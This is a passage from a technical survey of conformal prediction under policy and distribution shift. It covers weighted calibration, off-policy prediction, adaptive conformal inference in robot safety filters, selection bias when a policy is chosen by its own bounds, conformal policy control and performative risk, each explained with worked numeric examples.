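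Suppose the 99 calibration errands include 20 hilly and 79 flat ones, with a total weight of 20 × 3 + 79 × 0.5 = 99.5. If the next errand is hilly, its weight of 3 raises the total to 102.5. The margin is the smallest recorded error q such that errands with errors up to q make up at least 90% of that total, or 92.25. The new errand's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, and its weight doesn't count toward the 92.25. Recorded errands with errors above q can therefore have a combined weight of at most 99.5 − 92.25 = 7.25.

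Without weights, nine errands could have errors above the margin. With weights, only two can if the hilly errands have the largest errors, because three would have a combined weight of 9, which is over the limit. The margin therefore rises from the tenth largest error to the third largest.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary conformal prediction:

1. Mix the 99 old errands with the new one and forget which is which.
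2. If errand i is the new one, the probability of the whole collection is the old policy's probability for the other 99, times the new policy's probability for i. This equals the old policy's probability for all 100, times the density ratio of i.
3. The old policy's probability for all 100 is the same whichever errand is new, so the chance that errand i is the new one is proportional to its weight. **(This line uses the assumption that actions have unchanged effects. Otherwise the ratio would also depend on the outcome.)**
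4. The new error is therefore among the smallest errors that together hold 90% of the weight, with probability at least 90%.

In symbols, the chance that case i is the new one is

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new)

With equal weights, each share is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary proof. Only the shares matter, so the weights can all be off by the same factor.

The second step multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration cases. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states this condition, that the new distribution must be fixed beforehand and can't change with the observed data.

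If the new case's share of the weight exceeds α, the old cases together hold less than 1 − α and the bound is infinite. Suppose the driver who logged 90 Sunday trips and 10 weekday trips now drives only on weekdays. Each Sunday trip gets a weight of 0 and each weekday trip a weight of 10, so the next trip holds 10/110, or about 9.1%, of the total. The 90% bound is the slowest of the ten weekday trips, but the 95% bound is infinite. An evaluator using the 95% bound would veto the trip, which is inconvenient but correct because ten trips are too few to support that bound.

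### Where the weights come from

When a policy controls what happens, the density ratio splits into two parts:

w(s, a) = [ d_new(s) / d_old(s) ] × [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ]

The first part, the state part, compares how often each policy reaches situation s. The second, the action part, compares how often each policy takes action a in that situation. If both policies are computer programs, an evaluator can often calculate the action part directly from the programs' action probabilities. The state part is 1 at the first decision because the new policy hasn't yet affected which situations come up. At later decisions, it depends on the consequences of earlier actions, so it usually has to be estimated.

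A common way to estimate the ratio is to mix equal numbers of old and new cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a case a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This requires no new outcomes, which helps when outcomes take years to arrive, but it does require the situations that the new policy brings about. Beyond the first step, getting those situations means either running the new policy or simulating it with a world model, and the errors of a world model carry over into the weights.

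Estimated weights are exactly right for some distribution, though perhaps not the true one. Call the true distribution under the new policy Q and the one implied by the weights Q̂. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α under Q̂, and moving from Q̂ to Q changes the probability of any event by at most their total variation distance (TV). Therefore

P(the bound holds) ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂)

If the operator assumes that 60% of errands will be hilly and the true share is 70%, the distance is 0.1, so a nominal 90% bound holds at least 80% of the time. The proof requires that the weights come from data separate from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite many other guarantees for roughly known weights, including one that Lei and Candès published in 2021.

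Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to make some conditions more common than in the calibration set. Ordinary 90% intervals then covered 82.2% of outcomes. Correct weights raised this to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier gave 91.0%.

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than it did without a shift, because a few heavily weighted cases determine most of the margin. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of how many equally weighted cases the weighted ones are worth. Ten cases count as only about 3.3 if one has a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary calibration with the reduced number of cases, its coverage varied about as much as it had with weights.

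### A frozen world model on a robot arm

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) applied the method to a published world model without changing the model. The model predicts a numerical description of the next camera frame from two recent frames and the robot's movements. They used 192 one-step transitions from 15 runs in which a real robot arm picked up, pushed or folded objects.

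The model's errors tended to grow with the size of the movement, with a correlation of 0.80. Mittal and Gupta therefore simulated an old policy that favours small movements and a new one that favours large ones, by drawing from the same 192 transitions with different probabilities. In the strongest shift, the largest movement was about 20 times as likely under the new policy as the old one. They drew 500 cases for calibration and 10,000 for testing, and repeated this 50 times for each shift.

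The target was 90% coverage. The effective sample sizes are for learned weights without clipping.

| Distance between old and new | Ordinary bound | Correct weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.246 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.464 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
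| 0.637 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The ordinary bound's coverage fell by about 35 percentage points under the strongest shift, a little over half of the maximum loss of 63.7 points implied by the distance. Weighting recovered all of the lost coverage, and the learned weights did as well as the correct ones. The weighted margins were not much wider under the strongest shift (1.28) than with no shift (1.18).

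Clipping caps the weights, here at 5, to stop a few cases from dominating. With the strongest shift, coverage fell to 83.8% under clipping, even though the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125. The capped weights are correct for a different policy, one that makes fewer large movements, so the distance between the assumed and true distributions rose from 0.009 to 0.187.

A stricter coverage target would have led to many more vetoes. The weights of 500 calibration cases add up to about 500, so a new case with a ratio above about 5 holds more than 1% of the total weight, which makes its 99% bound infinite. Under the formula that Mittal and Gupta used for the strongest shift, slightly more than half of the new policy's cases would have infinite bounds, and an evaluator that needed 99% coverage would have to veto all of those cases.

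These results show that weighting works well when its assumptions hold, but the experiment was designed so that they would. No new policy moved the arm. Both policies drew transitions from the same recordings, so the effects of actions couldn't change. The old policy could draw every transition that the new one could, so the data support was complete. The classifier only had to learn how the ratio depends on the size of the movement, and the true relationship had exactly the form it assumed. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee covers one step, on average over cases, and requires full support and unchanged dynamics.

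They also use how well the classifier predicts to derive a limit on the coverage loss. Such a limit would be useful because nobody can compute the distance to an unknown distribution. In the experiment, however, it guaranteed only 66.5% to 72.4% coverage, while actual coverage was above 90%.

### Twenty steps instead of one

If an evaluator bounds the outcome of a whole run, the ratios multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.5 at each step gives a weight of about 3,300 after 20 steps.

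Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, while the new one chooses the first action 75% of the time. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. The effective sample size of 1,000 recorded runs is then about 800 if each run has one step, but only about 12 if each has 20 steps.

In a typical run, the new policy takes the first action 15 times out of 20, which gives a ratio of about 14. If the weights of the recorded runs add up to 1,000, as they do on average, this run accounts for about 1.3% of the total, so its 99% bound is infinite. If the new policy takes the first action all 20 times, even a finite 90% bound requires about 30,000 recorded runs.

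Whole-run calibration avoids adding up the failure rates of separate steps, but a new policy requires multiplying the ratios across steps. Bounding each step separately keeps the ratios smaller, but the failure rates add up again and the evaluator has to estimate the state part of each ratio.

Researchers have developed conformal methods for this problem, called off-policy prediction. Most earlier methods use old data to estimate a new policy's average outcome. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022) instead give an interval for a single outcome under the new policy, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. In a contextual bandit, the best action can depend on the situation, as when a doctor chooses a drug for a patient.

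An interval like this can show a patient the likely range of outcomes before the new policy picks a treatment. Because the treatment is still unknown, the weights must reflect how likely each outcome is under the two policies, and estimating that requires some knowledge of what the treatments do. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, and *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also deals with multi-step problems. The arithmetic above still applies to any method that weights whole paths.

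### Limiting the change between policies

Density ratios don't work if the new policy takes actions the old one never took. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) avoid ratios by limiting how much a world model's error can grow when one controller replaces another. Their controllers keep a system out of forbidden states even when the model's error is as large as a margin r.

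The first example shows what can go wrong if the margin comes from an old controller. An object starts somewhere between 0 and 1 and must not drop below 0. The model predicts that a positive push raises the object, but a positive push actually lowers it. The old controller always pushes with −0.3, which raises the object, so every run is safe. Over runs of 2 time units, the 90% margin for the model's error is about 1.34.

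A new controller with this margin is designed to raise the object fast enough to outweigh an error of 1.34. It relies on the model's sign, so it pushes with at least +0.84, and nearly every run ends below 0. The margin was correctly calibrated for the old controller, but using it as a precaution made the new controller fail.

The remedy starts from an assumption. From any given starting point, switching to the new controller increases the largest model error during the run by at most M. If the calibrated margin under the old controller is q, then a margin of q + M is valid for the new one:

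r_new ≥ q_old + M

M depends on the new controller, which depends on r_new, so M and r_new must be solved for together. This is easy if changing the margin by one unit changes the error by at most κ, with κ below 1. Suppose the old margin was 2, runs with it give a calibrated margin of 1.5, and κ is 0.3. The new margin is then about 1.62, which is 1.5 plus 0.3 times the 0.38 reduction from the old margin. After each update, the new controller generates fresh runs and the calculation is repeated.

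Finding M requires knowing how sharply the real system can respond to small changes in its state or in the controller's actions. This is much less than an accurate model, but the calibration data don't automatically supply it. The value of M given by the general formula also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating M from data when the formula is too conservative, though this somewhat reduces confidence in the guarantee.

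One of their tests used a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, 20 successive controllers, 200 calibration runs per controller and a coverage target of 90%. A margin calibrated only once covered the model's error in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating after each update raised this to 87.2%, and also adding the extra allowance M raised it to 99.8%. The test is evidence that M protects coverage. It gives no evidence that M prevented collisions, because all three versions avoided the obstacles in every run.

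### Learning from new outcomes

The most direct remedy is to run the new policy, record the outcomes and calibrate again. If the policy then stays fixed, the new calibration cases are exchangeable with later ones. This method requires no ratio estimate and works even if actions now have different effects.

Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, recalibrate while training a language model, a policy that changes with every update. Their method samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. To save computing time, it stops sampling answers to mathematical and scientific questions once a calibrated set of plausible answers has shrunk to one. At regular intervals, the current model answers the calibration questions again and the program recomputes the thresholds. Fayyazi and colleagues report 49% to 70% fewer samples during training with no loss of accuracy.

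The paper's coverage theorem applies to a fixed policy, so between recalibrations the thresholds in use were calibrated on a slightly older model. This mismatch does little harm here, because a mistaken stop only loses a training opportunity or wastes some computing time, and the program can immediately check new answers against known ones. When an evaluator screens medical treatments, a mistake can do serious harm, and the outcomes can't be checked immediately.

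Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the bound after every outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working failure rate αₜ, which sets the width of the next bound, and updates it by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)

Here γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 (the step size used in the paper's tests), each failure lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and widens the next bound. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one failure.

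The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about where the data come from. After T cases,

| share of failures − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value of the working rate. If that is 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. The share of failures is then within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 2 points after 10,000.

This holds because a working rate below 0 makes the bound infinite, and an infinite bound can't fail. The working rate can therefore never fall far below 0, which limits how many excess failures can build up. With these settings, the number of failures never exceeds 10% of the cases by more than 21, though the first 23 bounds could all fail.

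Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, an ordinary conformal bound failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive bound stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year periods. The adaptive bound also did well on the other 11 stocks they examined.

An average over a long period can hide a shorter period of poor coverage, though. A method that gave an infinite bound nine times out of ten and an impossibly narrow one the rest of the time would also satisfy the guarantee. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version of the method that limits errors over shorter periods and doesn't require the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025)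 changes how past errors enter the bound, so that it adapts sooner. The update rule and the long-run guarantee stay the same.

### The first irreversible harm

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter, an evaluator that overrides a robot's planned action when that action looks dangerous. After each step, the filter compares the state that the world model predicted with the state inferred from the camera. It uses the recent errors to set the size of a region around the next prediction, then judges the planned action by the worst state in that region.

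In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error jumped at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that the car hit under three other filters. The method also prevented many failures when a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The method worked because the model's errors became visible while there was still time to prevent harm.

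Cao and Bansal call their method "reactive" and say that it offers no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem only loosely limits how often the error exceeds the margin. For a 100-step run with the settings for their simulated robot arm, the limit is 47% of steps, with 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may be false if the calibration runs contain none of the recovery moves that the filter triggers.

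Some harms come without any such warning. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, that may be the first large error after many accurate predictions, and the update rule can widen only the bounds that come after it.

A stricter target doesn't solve this, because the bound becomes infinite only after the disaster has happened. Suppose α and the starting value are both 0.0001, to allow one failure in 10,000, and the step size is still 0.005. The first failure pushes the working rate to about −0.0049, and each later success raises it by only 0.0000005. The bound then stays infinite for about 9,800 cases, and an evaluator would approve nothing during that time.

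Recalibration has the same weakness, because the new policy has to run before anyone can calibrate a bound for it. If the new policy causes serious harm in 1% of runs, it will do so about 100 times while the operator collects the 9,999 runs needed to calibrate a bound with a failure rate of one in 10,000.

An operator can reduce this risk by trying the new policy in a simulator, under close supervision, or with backups of everything it could damage. But the trial runs have to be exchangeable with the real ones, and if a supervisor steps in to prevent an accident, the calibration data won't include the outcome the policy would have caused.

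## Whether coverage survives when the bound is used to choose the policy

Computing a bound for each of several candidate policies and adopting the policy with the best bound can invalidate that bound. This can happen even if the operator wrote every candidate in advance and weighted the old records correctly.

### The best of 100 bounds

Suppose an operator compares 100 policies that are all worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting 1.645 from an estimate gives a 95% lower bound on that policy's value. Each bound is false only when its estimate exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time.

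The policy with the highest bound is also the one with the highest estimate. Its bound is false if even one of the 100 estimates exceeds 1.645, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The chosen bound therefore fails 99.4% of the time. On average, it puts the value of a worthless policy at 0.86 or more.

The failure rate is this high because the policies are equally good and their errors are independent. If one policy were worth 10 and the rest 0, the operator would almost always pick the good one, and its bound would fail only 5% of the time. If the 100 policies were nearly identical, their estimates would be too high or too low together, and the failure rate would again be close to 5%.

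Restoring 95% coverage for whichever policy the operator picks requires each bound to fail at most 0.05% of the time, which raises the margin from 1.645 to 3.29. The pessimistic learner's bounds already include a similar correction, since they hold for all actions at once. The correction makes an evaluator stricter. A policy with an estimate of 3 has a lower bound of about 1.36 without the correction and −0.29 with it, so an evaluator with a threshold of 0 would veto the policy only with the correction.

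Covering a million policies would require a margin of only 5.33. But the errors would have to follow the normal curve out to events with a probability of one in 20 million, which they rarely do in practice. The operator also has to know how many policies were considered, and there is no clear count when an algorithm gradually adjusts a neural network instead of choosing from a list.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose the policy with one part of the data and evaluate it with the rest. With an even split, the standard error rises from 1 to about 1.41, and the 95% margin is 2.33. This is narrower than the corrected margin for 100 policies, and it doesn't depend on how many policies the operator considered.

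However, the second half of the data can be used only once. If the chosen policy's bound is disappointing and the operator tries the next-best policies in turn until one passes, the bound is again being used to choose the policy, and its coverage is no longer guaranteed.

Splitting the data also doesn't ensure that the chosen policy is good. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose choosing a policy partly by how clearly the held-out data could confirm its improvement. When a policy differs sharply from the recorded behaviour, a few held-out cases get very large weights, so the estimate of its improvement is noisy. They show that the policy with the best expected test result stays close to the recorded one and makes a small improvement that the data can confirm.

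### One bound for each action

The same problem arises with bounds on single outcomes. Suppose a doctor can choose among 20 treatments, and an evaluator gives a lower bound on the outcome of each. For every patient, exactly one of the 20 bounds is too high, and each treatment's bound is too high for 5% of patients, so every treatment has 95% coverage. But a bound that is too high may well be the highest of the 20. If it always is, a doctor who picks the treatment with the highest bound always picks the one whose bound is wrong, and coverage for the chosen treatment is zero.

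Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, call the missing property policy-coupled coverage. If L(x, a) is the lower bound for action a in situation x, and π(x) is the action with the highest lower bound, it requires

P( outcome of π(X) ≥ L(X, π(X)) ) ≥ 1 − α

They prove that, in their framework, choosing the action with the best worst case is optimal for a cautious decision-maker who knows only this about the outcomes. So the rule is sensible, but the bounds need to be calibrated for it.

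Their procedure splits the records into three parts. The first trains a model of the outcomes, and the second determines which treatment the rule will choose for each kind of patient. The third calibrates the bounds, using only patients who received the treatment the rule would have chosen. Each of these patients gets a weight of one over the probability that the old policy would give them that treatment. Calibration can change the bounds but not which treatment has the best one, so chance errors in the calibration data can't affect the rule's choice.

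The method leaves most of the calibration records unused. If the old policy assigned the 20 treatments at random, only one record in 20 matches the rule's choice. A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 matching records, which requires about 380 calibration records. Zheng and Jin report that their method kept its coverage in simulations and in a real email-marketing experiment, and that it gave better worst-case results than existing methods.

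### Feedback covariate shift

In protein engineering, researchers measure some proteins, train a model on the results, and use the model to propose new proteins that should be better. Fannjiang and colleagues named the resulting problem feedback covariate shift. The measured data determine which new cases come up, but they don't change the outcome of any given case, such as how bright a particular protein is.

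The proof for ordinary weights breaks down here, because it assumes the same new policy whichever case is the new one. Suppose an engineer has measured proteins A, B and C, and the model proposes D. If B had been the new protein instead, the model would have trained on A, C and D, and might have favoured quite different designs. The weights therefore have to change:

ordinary weight of case i = p(case i | actual design policy) / p_old(case i)

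feedback weight of case i = p(case i | design policy learned from all the other cases) / p_old(case i)

In the second formula, "all the other cases" includes the new protein, whose brightness nobody has measured yet. The method tries each value in a list of possible brightnesses. For each value, it retrains the model with each case left out in turn and computes the weights and errors. It keeps the value in the interval unless the new protein's error would be unusually large.

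This can require a lot of computing. With 96 measured proteins and 111 possible values, it means training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For some simple models, including the one in the first experiment below, algebra reduces the number to 97. Engineers with plenty of data can avoid the problem by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating on another. The design policy then doesn't depend on the calibration cases, and ordinary weights are enough.

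Fannjiang and colleagues tested the feedback weights on a set of fluorescent proteins in which earlier researchers had measured all 8,192 possible variants, so they could check any design the model proposed. They trained the model on 96, 192 or 384 variants and sampled a new one with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). At λ = 0, every variant is equally likely, and higher values favour variants the model predicts to be bright.

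With a target of 90%, coverage over 2,000 trials reached at most 92.4%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. But they widened as λ rose. With 96 training proteins and λ at 4 or more, many intervals included the whole range of brightness in the data, so an engineer would learn nothing from them.

Fannjiang and colleagues also tried ordinary weights, which ignore the feedback and have no coverage guarantee when the same data train and calibrate the model. In this experiment, the intervals were often wider than those with feedback weights, and their coverage tended to be higher than necessary. The difference was smaller with more training data or a lower λ, because swapping one protein then changes the design policy less.

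The second experiment concerned the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It had over 8.5 million measured sequences, enough to train a neural network and calibrate on separate data. Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals.

### Choosing the rule by its bounds

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to set λ. The intervals contain information that the predictions lack. For one colour of fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2, fewer designs had a lower bound above the true brightness of one of the natural parent proteins.

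The guarantee applies only to a design rule that the engineer has already settled on, such as "train the model, then sample with λ = 4". An engineer who computes intervals for seven values of λ and keeps the most attractive one is again choosing among bounds. *Conformal Policy Control* states that using the sets to select a policy creates a further dependence on the data, which voids the sets' coverage guarantee.

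If the engineer lists the seven values beforehand, a correction for seven comparisons works here too. Bounds with 98.6% coverage for each value guarantee 90% coverage for whichever one the engineer picks. But lowering each value's permitted failure rate from 10% to 1.4% would give more designs infinite intervals.

In principle, the engineer could treat the comparison as part of the design rule, because the theory allows the rule to depend on the data in almost any way. But the engineer would then have to recompute the weights for the longer rule, and the resulting interval might not be as favorable as the one that led to the choice. Comparing again would change the rule again. An earlier attempt to combine conformal sets with optimization had a similar circularity, because it needed a policy whose own bounds justified choosing it.

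*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster et al., 2024) extends the feedback weights to repeated rounds, in which each policy can depend on everything observed so far. Computing the exact weights requires summing the probabilities of all the orders in which the cases could have arrived. With 10 earlier cases, about 3.6 million orders put any given case last, and with 20, more than two billion billion do. As with a single round, the guarantee covers the cases that a given sequence of rules produces, but not a policy picked by comparing the bounds.

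### Calibrating the policy itself

Conformal policy control, a method from 2026, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The operator starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π₁ that should earn more but may be dangerous. A cap β limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one:

new probability of action a ∝ min( π₁(a), β × π₀(a) )

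The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are three actions, which cause harm 1%, 5% and 40% of the time:

| Cap β | Action A (1% harm) | Action B (5% harm) | Action C (40% harm) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 or less (safe policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 11.2% |
| 12 or more (optimized policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.6% |

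If the limit α is 10%, the right cap is somewhere between 0.5 and 2. The operator doesn't know the harm rates, but has records of what happened under the safe policy and knows how likely each policy is to take each action. The method therefore does the following:

1. Start with the lowest cap, which gives the safe policy.
2. Weight each recorded action by how much more likely it is under the capped policy than under the policies that produced the records.
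3. Compute the weighted average loss, counting the next action as if it had the largest possible loss B and the largest possible weight.
4. If the result is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last cap that passed.

The direction of the search matters because harm does not always rise with the cap. Suppose only action B did harm, 20% of the time. The four policies in the table would then have average harm of 5%, 10%, 12% and 6%. With a limit of 8%, the optimized policy would be acceptable, but the search would stop before reaching it. This gives up some reward but keeps the operator from choosing a distant policy whose estimated harm is low by chance.

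The program can run the capped policy by drawing actions from the optimized policy and rejecting some at random. With β = 2 in the table, it accepts every A and B but only one C in six. Overall it accepts half of all draws, so each action takes two draws on average. An evaluator that works this way makes C rarer without judging whether a particular C is dangerous.

The chosen cap still depends on the calibration data, so a lucky set of records can lead to a cap that is too high. The main theorem accounts for this with a stability term:

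expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε limits the average relative change in the cap when one case replaces another in the calibration. With α = 0.1 and B = 1, the theorem limits the expected loss to 0.1 + 0.9ε. If swapping a case changes the cap by 2% on average, the expected loss is at most 0.118. If the average change is 50%, the limit is 0.55, which is of little use. If the program tries only caps that double at each step, any swap that moves the choice by one step changes the cap by 100%, so such swaps must be rare for the limit to be useful.

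This method handles the selection problem better than a bound that ignores the choice of policy, but the guaranteed limit is α plus an extra term whose size the operator has to determine. The theorem also requires the exact weights, which sum over all orders of arrival. In practice, the method treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from samples. Treating them as a mixture is exact in the first round, when every record comes from the safe policy, but not necessarily after that.

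A safe starting policy may be easy to find if α is loose and hard to find if it is strict. The situations that come up must also stay the same, because the weights correct only for changes in how the policy acts. The method can make rare behaviour more common, but it can't certify an action the safe policy never takes, because β × 0 is 0 for any finite cap β. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that the policies share the same possible actions.

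Meeting a strict limit also takes a lot of data. With β = 2, the capped policy takes action C four times as often as the safe policy. If the limit α is one in 10,000 and the largest possible loss is 1, meeting it takes about 40,000 recorded actions, none of them harmful. With fewer, the next action's share of the weight would exceed the limit by itself.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average over situations and calibration sets. *Conformal Policy Control* contrasts this with Seldonian algorithms, an older family of methods that return a policy only when there is strong evidence that it meets the user's constraint. These methods protect better against an unlucky calibration set, but they can't make a dangerous policy safe enough to run.

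### Three experiments with conformal policy control

The first experiment tested a related method that calibrates a threshold, not a policy. A filter removed claims with low confidence scores from a language model's answers to medical questions. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share by removing true claims, so the standard version of conformal risk control doesn't apply. The new method kept the share at or below every target tested. It retained at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more.

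In the second experiment, a program chose records to add to its training data from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. An artificial constraint made unusual records, which such a program tends to choose, likely to be off limits. With a 20% limit on violations, conformal policy control kept them at the target while the model's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than without control.

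The third experiment is closest to an agent that keeps optimizing. In a task meant to resemble designing biological molecules, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols and trained on the results after each round. Some sequences were infeasible (they broke the rules of the task). Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With control, the user could hold that share near a chosen limit while the proposals still improved.

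Moderate control led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer trials. But the moderate limits were above 60%, which is tolerable when an infeasible sequence only wastes a trial and would be unacceptable for serious harm. The experiments are good evidence that the cap controls how often a constraint is broken, even over repeated rounds with approximate weights, but they don't test the strict limits that an evaluator guarding against disasters would need.

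### Treating only when harm looks unlikely

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) takes a different approach to deciding whether to treat a person. It counts a person as harmed if the outcome is bad with the treatment but would have been good without it. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, a policy that maximizes the average outcome treats everyone. Jin and Egami instead limit the probability that the next person receives the treatment and is harmed by it.

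Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. Suppose 80% of one kind of patient do well with a treatment and 70% do well without it. At most 20% can be harmed, since only 20% do badly when treated. The true figure could be as low as zero, and no amount of data on these outcomes can determine it.

The method therefore treats any harm that the data can't rule out as real. A treated person with a bad outcome may have been harmed, and an untreated person with a good outcome might have been harmed if treated. For each kind of patient, the method uses whichever group gives the tighter limit on harm, which in the example is the treated group. It then uses a model trained on separate data to rank people by expected gain per unit of possible harm.

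For a new person, the method counts the calibration cases who may have been harmed and who looked at least as promising as the new person. It adds 1 to this count and divides by the number of calibration cases plus 1. The result is a conformal p-value, and the new person gets the treatment only if it is at most α. Suppose α is 5% and there are 199 calibration cases. If 7 of them meet both conditions, the p-value is 8/200 = 4%, so the new person is treated. If 12 do, the p-value is 13/200 = 6.5%, so the new person is not treated.

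This guarantee has no stability term, even though the calibration data help decide whom to treat, because the ranking comes from other data and the limit α is fixed beforehand. Nobody compares policies by their calibrated results. If an operator tried several rankings on the calibration data and kept the one that treated the most people, the guarantee would no longer apply.

The finite-sample guarantee requires outcomes that are either good or bad, a randomized trial with known treatment probabilities, and a new person from the same population. For ordinary records, where those probabilities must be estimated, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. The limit is a share of everyone the policy considers, not just of those it treats, as with an evaluator's approvals.

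Jin and Egami applied the method to a study in which an AI system tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they report that the method tightly controlled the harm rate. For a single yes-or-no decision, its guarantee is cleaner than that of conformal policy control, but it doesn't extend to an agent that has thousands of possible actions and changes its policy after every round.

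### When the policy changes what actions cause

All of these methods assume that an action has the same effects under the new policy as under the old one. A bank's lending rule can break this assumption, because applicants who learn the rule may change their spending to qualify, and a loan can itself make default more or less likely. Researchers call predictions "performative" when acting on them changes the outcomes they are about.

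Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with this by loosening a rule in small steps. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 1 − θ. It starts with θ = 1, which means lending to practically nobody. After each round it collects new outcomes and moves to the lowest θ′ for which

estimated loss at θ′ + margin for chance + τ × (θ − θ′) ≤ α

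The last term on the left allows for people's reactions and grows with the size of the step. Suppose θ is now 0.80, the limit α is 0.10, the margin for chance is 0.01 and τ is 0.5. If the estimated loss at 0.75 is 0.06, the total is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.095, so the bank can lower θ to 0.75. If the estimated loss at 0.70 is 0.07, the total is 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.13, so the bank can't lower θ to 0.70 yet. After a round at 0.75, the bank has new outcomes that include people's reactions so far, and the allowance starts again from zero.

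With high probability, the loss stays within the limit in every round. This guarantee requires τ to be larger than the true sensitivity γ, which is the most the distribution of losses can shift for each unit of change in θ. Li and colleagues measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which losses have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest judging its size from knowledge of the field. If γ were 1 in the example, people's reactions to the step from 0.80 to 0.75 could raise the loss by 0.05, to 0.11.

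Moving cautiously is also slow. With these numbers, the bank could take up to 50 rounds to get within 0.04 of the limit. Using Hoeffding's inequality with an overall confidence of 95%, a margin of 0.01 requires about 38,000 outcomes in each round. If the bank has to wait a year to see who defaults, the process could take decades. Choosing a much larger τ to be safe would make the steps even smaller.

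Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask instead what happens once the process settles down. At equilibrium, retraining the model on the data that its own use generates no longer changes it. They measure sensitivity by L, the largest change in total variation distance for each unit of change in the model. If the current model is within a distance d of equilibrium, and the operator calibrates on fresh data from that model, then

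coverage at equilibrium ≥ 1 − α − L × d

As with estimated weights, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which here is at most L × d. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, a 90% bound still has at least 88% coverage.

The Wasserstein distance wouldn't be enough here. If every loss rose by 0.001, the distance would be only 0.001, but all the outcomes could move from just inside a bound to just outside it.

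In a simple lending model, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants' scores. If a loan changes that probability by 20 percentage points and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2. If the scores cluster around the cut-off so that the density there is 4, L is 0.8. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that the data needed for a given accuracy grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², which is about 1.6 times the usual amount for L = 0.2 and 25 times for L = 0.8.

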